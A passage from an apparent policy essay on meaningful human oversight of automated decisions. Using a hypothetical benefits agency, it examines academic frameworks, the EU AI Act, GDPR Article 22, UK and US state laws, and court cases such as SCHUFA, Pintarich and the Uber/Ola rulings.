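- People and AI components have compatible representations of the task, its context and each other's abilities. In hiring, for example, employers, applicants and the model need to agree on what counts as teamwork.
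- People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
- Explicit links connect what the system does with the decisions of people who know they are responsible. Those people are aware of their responsibility when they decide, and anyone investigating an outcome can find the decisions that led to it.

Under the first property, the agency could declare that months with early paydays lay outside the model's domain, which would give someone grounds to halt the flags for those months. The last property applies to the 500 unread files. A proper record would lead back to the programmer who made suspension the default, and that programmer should have known at the time that the setting would cut off people's income.

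The property about ability and authority has most to do with the actor. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take over a rule of consistency from research on human–machine systems:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Each of the ten caseworkers has 200 flagged files but time to review only 150. If the agency holds a caseworker responsible for all 200, it breaks the rule, whatever powers her job description lists. In the paper's hiring example, a manager who has the final say but merely signs off on the model's recommendations has authority without the ability to use it. An employer who receives the scores only after the selection is over has no control over it. This last case comes close to specifying a step in the process, because the employer must receive the scores while the outcome can still change.

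But an appeals officer also satisfies the rule if she has enough time and is responsible only for restoring payments. The rule can show that an actor is overburdened, but not which of two suitable actors to choose. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard the four properties as necessary but not sufficient, and leave designers to work out how much of each a given context needs.

### What an individual overseer needs

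In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assess the overseer instead of the whole system. They treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms and take reducing risk as the main aim of oversight. They define a person as effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have causal power, meaning she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She must have epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about the situation and what she can do about it. She must have self-control, so she can decide on a course of action and carry it out. She must also have fitting intentions, meaning she wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due.

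The first three conditions together make someone morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) gives some support to the link between choice and responsibility. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This is evidence of how overseers perceive their role, not of how much risk they prevent.

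A caseworker at the agency could fail any of the conditions. If her "clear" button only records an opinion for her team leader, who never reads it, she has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, like a stop button that does not work. On day nine, she fully understands the man's bank statement, but her epistemic access is incomplete because she doesn't know whether she may rely on it. An unclear authority rule therefore obstructs effective oversight. Her self-control may suffer if monotonous files make her attention drift.

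Her intentions may no longer fit the role if the agency also judges her by the money she recovers. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a hiring manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the candidates who look strongest. They add that accountability can help or hinder. A caseworker who expects to explain her decisions may read more carefully, but if she has to file a report after every override, she may let doubtful flags stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds ideas from work psychology to the four conditions and suggests that a satisfying job could make fitting intentions more likely.

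Once an agency has named the risk, it can use causal power to decide at which step to place human oversight. If the risk is that people miss their rent, only the caseworker design gives someone the power to prevent it. The appeals officer can act only after the suspension, and the manager in the sampling design cannot prevent the harm in any single case. If the risk is that people permanently lose money they are due, the appeals officer also has the necessary power, and may have more time for each case.

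The conditions are less specific about the basis. They don't specify whether a bank statement is enough, and "sufficient" knowledge could mean almost anything from a glance at the file to a full investigation. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness by arguing that different settings need different amounts of knowledge and power. That is reasonable for a general definition, but the agency has only one setting and could be more exact.

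### Choosing what the human is for

Reducing risk is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers must first be clear about why they want a human involved. The paper identifies nine possible roles, which can overlap. The table applies five of them to the agency, and each leads to a different authority rule.

| Role | Step | Actor | Basis |
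|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the output | Before day ten | A caseworker with access to the wage records | Evidence about this claimant |
| Acting as a backstop when the system fails | As soon as the failure shows | A manager who can halt the run | A pattern across many files |
| Giving reasons | When the letter goes out | Someone who can explain the flag | None, because an explanation changes nothing by itself |
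| Respecting dignity | Before the suspension | Someone who will listen to the claimant | The claimant's own account |
| Bearing responsibility | Any time | A named senior official | None, unless the official can also override |

Correction itself covers several tasks, which Crootof and colleagues list separately. A caseworker who clears the flag on the man whose employer paid him early corrects an error. In another case, the model might be right that a woman was overpaid, but she is in hospital and would lose her home if the payment stopped. Postponing the suspension would adapt a correct output to her situation, and the caseworker would need different grounds for doing so. To correct bias, a caseworker may need to compare many files before she can see that the model treats one group unfairly.

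Caseworkers also have limited time to divide among these roles. If listening to each claimant doubled the time per file, the ten caseworkers would finish 750 files before the suspensions began, instead of 1,500. They would give more claimants a respectful hearing but leave more errors uncorrected. Telling them to make their oversight more meaningful would not resolve this conflict. Crootof and colleagues conclude that policymakers should regulate the combined system of human and machine, not just insert a person into it. For the agency, that would mean setting caseworkers' workloads as well as their powers.

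### Control set in advance

Some critics of autonomous weapons believe control requires a person at the moment of decision. Human Rights Watch has argued that people should control individual attacks, not just overall operations, and the scholar Peter Asaro has called for a human decision close in time to each attack. Wood disputes this. Soldiers plant anti-tank mines and fire long-range artillery without controlling what happens at the point of impact, and few people conclude they lack control of their weapons.

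Wood would instead limit the weapon before its release. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can distinguish tanks from cars but not from farm machinery. Its operators can keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working. They can restrict its range, set it to switch off after an hour, and require several sensors to agree before it attacks. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh and places meaningful control in the "policy loop", where people set the rules, rather than in the "firing loop", where the machine carries them out. The people setting the rules must understand the system well enough to foresee its effects, and Wood doubts that anyone should deploy weapons that keep learning in the field.

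The same approach could help the man with two wages more reliably than the ten caseworkers do. Before the monthly run, the manager could exclude anyone whose second wage arrived just before a public holiday. The man would then keep his payment even if no one had time to open his file. This authority rule is unusually complete because it specifies who acts (the manager), when (before the run), and on what basis (the model's known weaknesses).

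Wood also explains why a person's presence can add little to oversight. A machine is "will-extending" if it carries out what its user has decided, and "will-offloading" if its user defers to it. Military decision-support systems only make recommendations, but officers who defer to them control very little, even if they personally approve every strike. A caseworker who signed each suspension because the model recommended it would be in the same position.

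Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already answered a similar argument. The legal scholar Mark Roorda had claimed that commanders keep control of autonomous weapons if they follow NATO's targeting procedures. They agreed that control can work at a distance, but argued that a procedure does not guarantee that the commander understands the weapon. Understanding it may involve judging how it will behave in a particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with it, and whether staff could switch it off at once. Commanders may also feel less responsible for what a machine does. Wood requires competence too, so the remaining dispute is largely about whether real commanders, or benefits managers, can know enough in advance.

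They also disagree about what counts as losing control. Wood imagines a smart thermostat that cools an office to suit its owner, who is wearing a thick sweater. A visiting colleague has a medical condition and may fall ill. On Wood's view, the owner controls the thermostat and has just forgotten the colleague. By the same reasoning, a manager who forgot about public holidays would still have meaningful control of the monthly run. That may be the right way to assign blame, but the agency's pledge would then give little protection to a claimant who relied on it.

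Limits set in advance also cannot cover an exception that nobody foresaw, such as back pay after a tribunal case. Wood accepts some such mistakes, comparing them to the unpredictable scatter of fragments from a grenade. The comparison suits weapons that nobody can recall, but the agency can cancel a suspension at any time in the first ten working days, and doing so takes a caseworker about half an hour. Wood's argument shows that control does not always need a person at the moment of decision, but it gives the agency no good reason to do without one when an override takes so little time.

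The agency could use both kinds of control. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes three policies that Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed for weapons. Under "boxed autonomy", people confine the system to set limits. Under "supervised autonomy", they monitor it and intervene when necessary. Under "denied autonomy", a person controls every critical event. Amoroso and Tamburrini later proposed if-then rules that match the level of human control to the system's task, where it operates and how it works. At the agency, such a rule could let the model suspend small supplementary payments within fixed limits, but require a caseworker's approval whenever a suspension would remove a household's only income.

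## What do laws on human oversight specify, and what do they leave open?

A legislature could require the benefits agency to get a caseworker's approval before any suspension that would remove a household's only income. Few laws on automated decisions are that exact. Most require some human role and leave the rest to the organisation, though they differ in how much they leave open. These laws can be compared using the parts of an authority rule (step, actor, basis, effect and later review).

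### Override and stop in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for sorting CVs and scoring credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, also covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits, so the agency's model would be high-risk.

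Article 14 mainly binds the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
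- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Points (a) to (c) concern what overseers know. Point (d) describes an override but gives no grounds for one. It also leaves open the step at which an override happens, because "reverse" seems to include undoing an output after it has taken effect. On day nine, the caseworker could infer from point (d) that the software must let somebody cancel the man's flag, but could not tell whether his bank statement is enough to justify cancelling it.

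Point (e) of Article 14 describes a stop, but the phrase "safe state" needs interpreting. If someone halted the agency's model on day five, a separate timer could still suspend the flagged payments on day ten. An engineer cannot tell from Article 14 whether the safe state for a benefits run is one in which payments continue or one in which they stop.

A duty to build a working button secures what Hohfeld called the physical ability to act, but the legal power to cancel a suspension has to come from the agency or from the law that governs it. Point (d) still rules out the sampling design, under which no overseer could override a particular output, unless the agency can argue that individual overrides are inappropriate or disproportionate. That would be difficult when an override takes half an hour. This is progress, because the pledge of fairness, transparency and accountability excluded none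 of the three designs. But Article 14 still seems to allow both the design that lets caseworkers clear flags and the one that leaves every correction to an appeals officer.

Article 14(5) is much more exact. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule therefore specifies which step needs confirmation, how many people must confirm it, and that no action is taken by default. Either person can block the action by declining to confirm the match, though the Act does not define how strong a resemblance they should require. EU or national law can also waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Authorities presumably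 most want such systems in these fields, so the Act's most exact oversight rule may not apply very often.

### The deployer's duties

Article 26 comes closest to naming an actor for the other high-risk systems. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). It does not specify which post these people must hold, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The agency could appoint its caseworkers, the manager or an appeals officer. A court could appoint the judge who already uses the system to help decide cases, an arrangement that *Judges-in-the-loop?* examines.

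McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that "Nobody says who exactly the person is." This is slightly unfair to the legislature, because one article has to work for banks, hospitals and welfare offices, which have no post in common. But the Act could have required each deployer to name the post and list its powers.

Article 26 also does not define "authority". The word most naturally means authority to do what Article 14(4) describes, including overriding an output, since training someone to recognise errors they could not correct would have little point. On that reading, the agency must give at least one person the power to override. An employer reluctant to give staff that power might claim that authority to monitor the system and report problems is enough.

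Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend use of a system when they have reason to consider that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used according to its instructions. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. "Reason to consider" is a fairly low threshold, but the duty falls on the organisation. If a payroll error produced hundreds of false flags, each of the ten caseworkers might see a few dozen odd files, and nobody would have the job of concluding that the agency had reason to suspend the model.

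Under the Act, the agency must tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them. Article 86 also gives many people harmed by such a decision the right to an explanation. Neither provision gives them the right to have the decision overridden.

### Gaps that Enqvist and Fink identify

In *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, Enqvist (2023) examined what people were to oversee under the Commission's original proposal, when, and who was to do it. She found gaps and unclear wording, and warned against relying too much on providers to secure the means of oversight. The final Act kept much of that reliance. Under Article 14(3), the provider identifies the oversight measures and either builds them into the system or leaves them for the deployer to carry out. The company that sold the agency its model might supply an excellent screen for reviewing flags,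 assuming that someone would open every file. It would have no reason to know that the agency has too few caseworkers to do that.

The legal scholar Melanie Fink's 2026 commentary on Article 14, summarised in Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), groups the requirements for effective oversight by the overseer's authority, comprehension and working environment. Fink observes that the human could be an engineer at the training stage, a civil servant who reviews individual outputs, or someone who can stop the system, and that these roles require very different things. In her view, civil servants are set up to fail when they are formally responsible for decisions they lack the time or understanding to influence.

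Fink thinks oversight works best when an organisation defines its purpose in advance and gives people tasks they can do well. She argues that people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output, but can give an affected person a hearing. If she is right, the EU AI Act emphasises tasks to which people are less suited. Article 14(4) describes in some detail how people should be able to monitor, interpret and correct outputs, but never mentions listening to the person whom the decision affects, so a caseworker could satisfy it without hearing from that person.

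The gaps also make compliance hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The agency would do well on a checklist because it has a "clear" button, trained staff and a job description that contains the word "authority". A test that tracked the files would show that nobody opens 500 of them.

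### The postponed timetable

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to cover Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, lists eleven changes, none to the wording of Article 14 or 26.

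The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agency that bought its model in 2026 could therefore wait almost four years before Article 14 bound it, while a bank that bought a credit-scoring model at the same time and never significantly changed it would have no deadline.

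According to the amending regulation, the postponement is partly due to delays in the technical standards, which are supposed to turn the Act's requirements into specifications that companies can follow. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The 2026 amendments also direct the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and the Commission could use them to explain what "authority" means before the duties begin.

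### Article 22 of the GDPR

In the meantime, people in the EU rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions when a contract with the person requires them, when the person explicitly consents, or when a law authorises them and sets suitable safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would more likely rely on a law that authorises the decision, so its claimants' protection would depend on the safeguards in that law.

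Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer could try to escape it by having someone sign each rejection letter without reading it. Europe's data protection authorities ruled this out in joint guidelines, revised in 2018, which require oversight by someone who has the "authority and competence to change the decision" and who considers all the relevant data.

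If an organisation's reviewers lack authority, its decisions count as solely automated and the restrictions in Article 22 apply, though the organisation has not necessarily broken the law. It can avoid the restrictions by giving a reviewer real power before the decision, or accept them and, if an exception applies, offer human intervention afterwards. Article 22 does not settle which is better. Its scope also depends on which output counts as the decision, a question that has come before the EU's Court of Justice.

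### The UK's replacement

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*).

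Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use sensitive information, so an agency that used health records to decide disability benefits would face tighter conditions than one that checked only wages. Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about these decisions and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

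The ICO published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026. The consultation was open until 29 May, and the law firm Hogan Lovells expected a final version that summer. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) states that the text will be finalised after the consultation, so its details could change. The ICO also plans to use the guidance in writing a statutory code of practice. It had practical reasons to be specific, since its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

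According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a decision is "a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis", that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. It must involve some evaluation of personal information. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, the shop has made the decision. In the case of the man with two wages, the agency's model calculates a score from his records, which looks like evaluation. If the agency replaced the model with a fixed rule that suspends payments to anyone with two wages in a calendar month, it might argue that a manager made the decision when writing the rule. His payment would still stop, but he might lose the safeguards in Article 22C.

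The ICO's draft says that for human involvement to be meaningful, a person should review the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, consider the relevant data, and have both the training to understand the system and the "discretion and authority to alter the decision". This involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because some decisions would go unchecked, and designing the system does not count as meaningful involvement. The ICO's position differs from Wood's view of weapons, which is that people can keep meaningful control entirely through limits they set in advance.

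If caseworkers can clear flags, the 1,500 files they review properly have meaningful human involvement. The other 500 lack it, so the agency's decisions on those claimants are solely automated, even though all the claimants went through the same procedure.

The ICO distinguishes human involvement before a decision from human intervention, which a person requests after a solely automated decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) sets much the same expectations for reviewers' authority and training in both cases. Under this guidance, a reviewer who intervenes should also consider the original data and any new evidence from the person. The appeals-officer design lets the officer look only at new documents, so it would have to change to let the officer consider the bank statement already in the man's file. The sampling design fails as human intervention because a claimant cannot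 request a spot check and nobody may change an individual result.

An organisation must respond to such a request within a month, but can take two more months if the case is complex or the person has made several requests. Article 22C does not oblige it to keep paying in the meantime, so it could lawfully keep a claimant who appealed on day twelve waiting well past the day the rent was due. The guidance also doesn't set a standard of proof. Under it, the reviewer should read the bank statement and judge for herself whether it is enough.

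In a report on automated decisions of 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also wrote that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough", and that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds in *Human rights in the loop* that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee's recommendations included an AI bill and an independent statutory oversight body. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government's deadline for replying passed without any commitments.

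### California and Texas

American states have adopted both general and very specific rules. California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology are general. They apply when a business uses such technology to replace human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs and health care. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. As under the GDPR, the rules do not apply if a human is sufficiently involved. That person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

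California's rules generally require covered businesses to let people opt out of automated decision-making, unless they instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. California specifies what the reviewer must be able to do, as the ICO does, but it does not specify when an appeal should succeed.

Health insurance laws go further. Insurers often require approval before they pay for a treatment, and may refuse because they judge it medically unnecessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits an AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case, may decide that a treatment is not medically necessary. Whoever decides must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical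 history and individual circumstances.

This Californian provision is nearly a complete authority rule. It specifies the step (before a denial), the actor (a clinician with relevant competence) and the evidence. Older parts of the same law supply most of the rest. Insurers must use clinical criteria developed with practising clinicians, meet deadlines for their decisions, and give the treating provider the name and telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial. Patients who disagree can seek an independent medical review, whose result binds the insurer.

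Texas Insurance Code 4201.156, added in 2025, forbids companies that review treatment requests for insurers to use an automated decision system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". The state insurance commissioner may audit their use of such systems at any time. The section does not specify which human must decide, but a neighbouring provision already required proposed denials to go to an appropriate physician, dentist or other health care provider.

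The word "partly" could be read strictly or loosely. Suppose a system recommends refusing a scan, and a physician reads the recommendation, checks the records and agrees. The refusal is unlawful on a strict reading, because the system partly made the determination, but on a looser reading the physician made it with the system's help. California avoids some of this difficulty by stating what the clinician has to consider, although a clinician there could also rely heavily on the tool.

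These statutes are evidence that law can be specific enough to settle who decides. They don't show that broad norms contain the answer, because legislators had to choose the clinician, the evidence and the moment. The statutes also don't work by granting a power to override. A physician in California who refuses a treatment isn't overriding the software, because the software had no power to refuse it. In Baum and Laux's terms, these statutes make the human a gate, while most general laws would also accept a switch.

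### The laws compared

The table includes guidance where a law's own wording is too short to apply.

| Law | Step | Actor | Basis | Effect and default | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14(4) and 26(2) | While the system is in use | Someone suitable whom the deployer appoints | Open | Output overridden or system halted; default open | Deployer keeps logs; no review of overrides |
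| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Before any action on a biometric match | Two competent people | Separate verification; standard of proof open | No action unless both confirm | Open |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | When a risk becomes apparent | The deployer as an organisation | Reason to consider that use presents a risk | Use suspended | Provider or distributor and authority informed |
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Before the decision, or afterwards on request | Someone with authority and competence to change it | All relevant data; grounds open | Decision may change; default open | Complaint to a regulator or court |
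| UK Articles 22A to 22D, with the ICO's draft | Before the decision applies, or afterwards on request | A trained person with authority to alter it | Original data and any new evidence; grounds open | Decision may change; no duty to pause it | ICO advises monitoring how often reviewers change decisions |
| California's automated decision rules | Before the decision, or on appeal | Someone who can interpret the output and change the decision | Relevant information; grounds open | Decision may change; default open | Enforcement by the state |
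| California SB 1120 and related law | Before a denial, delay or change of care | A licensed clinician with relevant competence | Clinical criteria and the patient's own circumstances | The tool cannot deny care | Binding independent medical review |
| Texas Insurance Code 4201.156 and related law | Before an adverse determination | A physician or other appropriate provider | Medical necessity | The system cannot make the determination | Appeal, independent review and state audits |

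The basis is the element legislators most often leave open. They describe the actor better, but the general laws mostly list qualities that many employees could have. It is more surprising that legislators omit the default, since it determined what happened to the agency's 500 unread files.

### What the more exact laws have in common

The insurance laws and the two-person check in Article 14(5) each concern one kind of outcome. A legislator writing about refusals of medical treatment knows what the decision is, who loses by it and roughly what evidence exists. The wording of Article 14 had to cover an exam-marking system, a surgical robot and the agency's model. Kaplow's argument about rules and standards would lead us to expect this difference, because insurers make the same kind of decision so often that settling the procedure in advance is worth the work.

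These laws also forbid the harmful result until a person has acted. A deployer may not act on a face match that nobody has confirmed, and an insurer may not refuse a treatment request that no clinician has reviewed. This rule protects people best when they benefit from the status quo. A benefits claimant whose file nobody has opened would keep receiving money, but a patient whose request nobody has opened is still waiting for treatment, so the insurance laws also need deadlines.

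These laws are also one-sided. In California, software may still approve a treatment without a clinician, so insurers can reserve clinicians' time for the requests they might refuse. The benefits agency already works this way to some extent, because it reviews only the 2,000 payments its model flags and lets the other 98,000 through.

The insurance laws could be short because they could rely on existing medical institutions. A state board licenses physicians, the profession maintains clinical standards, and reviewers outside the insurer can check a refusal against those standards. Benefits caseworkers have no equivalent licence. A legislature that wanted to forbid suspending benefits without a competent caseworker's approval could copy the structure of SB 1120, but it would also have to define competence and decide whether a bank statement is good evidence of an early wage.

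## At which step can a person still change the outcome?

Most of these laws apply their safeguards to "the decision", so their effect depends on which act counts as the decision. When a process has several stages, an early stage may settle the result long before the official decision. For example, a bank officer may formally refuse a loan that a low credit score had already ruled out. Courts have disagreed about which stage counts as the decision in such cases, and identifying that stage does not always show who can still change the outcome.

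### When a credit score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts whether people will repay a loan by comparing them with groups with similar characteristics. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a Court of Justice of the European Union case usually called the SCHUFA ruling, arose after a lender received negative information from the agency and refused a loan to a woman, OQ. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions.

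The court disagreed, reading "decision" in Article 22 of the GDPR broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. Whether it affected OQ significantly depended on what lenders did with the score, and the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The judges concluded that if a lender draws strongly on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, which the GDPR prohibits unless an exception applies.

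The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank would be unable to explain it because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

Under this test, whether a score counts as a decision depends on what somebody else does with it. The same score is a decision at a bank that refuses nearly everyone below a certain value, but probably not at a bank whose officers approve half of the low scorers. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result therefore depends on a finding of fact about lenders. That seems a reasonable basis for a rule, since a bank cannot escape it just by calling an officer the decision-maker. But a rejected borrower cannot see how often the bank departs from the score.

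German courts later disagreed about who must prove whether a company relied heavily on a score. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court LG Bayreuth presumed that a business that pays for scores relies heavily on them, unless someone shows otherwise. Three months later, a Munich appeal court, OLG München (2025), required a claimant seeking to stop the scoring to show specifically that a company had based its decision about him at least largely on his score.

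Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four SCHUFA cases on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that SCHUFA won all four appeals but the court rejected much of its argument. A court in Dresden must rehear the cases and check whether each score really determined if a bank or shop would deal with the person. Where it did, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against each other, and it cannot refuse by making a general claim of trade secrecy. The judges also named six appeal courts that had asked too much of consumers. However, they doubted that the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. This is consistent with the EU ruling, because no lender acts on that score.

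Some commentators treated the German rulings as out of date because SCHUFA is already replacing its scoring model. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), warns that this view overlooks a dangerous precedent. The right in question applies only after somebody has lost a contract because of the score.

Calling the score a decision determines who owes OQ an explanation, but it does not get her the loan. SCHUFA can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score, but only the lender can reopen her application. An authority rule for credit would therefore need to establish two powers, one at each company, and require the lender to reconsider her application when the score changes.

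### A letter that decided nothing

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a software-generated letter that looked like a decision, though the tax office denied having made one. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including some A$335,000 in interest, and had applied to have the interest cancelled. In December 2014 a tax officer entered details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter stated that the office would accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this as a "payout figure" that included interest.

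The officer had not read the letter before it went out. According to Accountants Daily, the system did not let him customise the letter's wording or the interest calculation. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the due date. The tax office later refused to cancel most of the interest.

Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They accepted that, on a natural reading, the letter settled the whole debt. But in their view a decision to cancel interest needed both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of it, and no official had reached any conclusion about the interest. They acknowledged that the result might seem unfair, but thought such situations were "unlikely to arise very often".

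Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have held the tax office bound by its letter. The officer had the authority to decide, had discussed the application with Pintarich, and had deliberately generated a letter in response. Kerr asked whether the world at large would understand that letter as a decision. If officials could disown a letter by pointing to their private intentions, nobody could rely on one. Kerr also wrote that the legal conception of a decision "cannot be static", and doubted that such cases would stay rare, since government departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions.

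The majority's view has prevailed. In October 2018, the High Court refused permission to appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018). The tax office also endorsed the majority's test, in a statement that Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* calls troubling.

The European ruling concerned protection against automated decisions, while the Australian ruling concerned whether an official had used a statutory power. They do not contradict each other, but they could put competing pressures on a public agency. If the benefits agency's software mistakenly wrote to the man with two wages that it had cleared his flag, the majority's reasoning might still let the agency suspend his payment on day ten, because no caseworker had reached a conclusion. The agency could avoid the dispute by making any notice of clearance binding, whether a person or software produced it. Kerr mentioned an Australian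 statute on business names that already lets a computer program's decision count as the agency's own.

The tax officer also misunderstood his own powers. He thought a senior colleague had to approve any cancellation above A$75,000, but he could legally have cancelled the full amount himself. Pintarich's application therefore reached someone who could have settled the matter then by granting it, but the officer passed it up because he did not know he had that power.

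### Uber and Ola drivers

Courts sometimes find that software made a decision even when the company had a person officially make it. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three sets of claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one of them, summarised in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had told several drivers, without any personal contact, that it was deactivating their accounts for fraud, and they lost a significant part of their income.

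Uber argued that its risk staff had investigated the signals from its software and made the deactivation decisions themselves. A district court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had failed to show that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. The deactivations therefore counted as automated decisions, and Uber had to explain the logic behind them.

The drivers' requests in the Ola case concerned steps that hardly look like decisions. According to WageIndicator, they included a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys. A driver whose score affects which journeys he gets may earn less for weeks without anyone announcing a decision about him. Before the appeal, the district court had ordered Ola to explain one fully automated decision, which van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe as the first time a Dutch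 court recognised a right to such an explanation. According to IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings*, the appeal rulings extended drivers' access to the logic of systems for matching, fraud detection and dynamic pricing.

The drivers had asked for information, but six months after winning their appeal they still had no explanation. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April decision and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. An explanation this late may support a claim for compensation, but it cannot restore the work a driver has already missed.

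### The 900 applications nobody read

A person can also review some cases carefully after software has already decided most of them. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for ten jobs. A screening tool ranks them and forwards the top 100 to a manager, who spends ten minutes on each and hires ten people. The manager rejects 90 applicants after reading their applications properly. The other 900 are also rejected, but no person made a decision about any of them, and giving the manager more time for each shortlisted candidate would not help them.

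Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examine processes of this kind under the name of multi-stage profiling. They identify five complications for Article 22, and the hiring example contains all of them:

- Human input may be adequate overall but missing for a subset of people, here the 900.
- It is unclear where the decision lies. It could be the ranking, the cut-off at 100 or the manager's choice.
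- A significant effect could mean one that might happen or one that did. If the manager would have hired two of the 900 after reading everything, those two lost a job, while the other 898 lost only the chance of one.
- An early automated stage can foreclose results that a later human stage would have allowed. The manager cannot hire someone whose application never arrives.
- Attention to the final step can hide the importance of the earlier ones. An inspector who watched the manager at work would see only careful reading.

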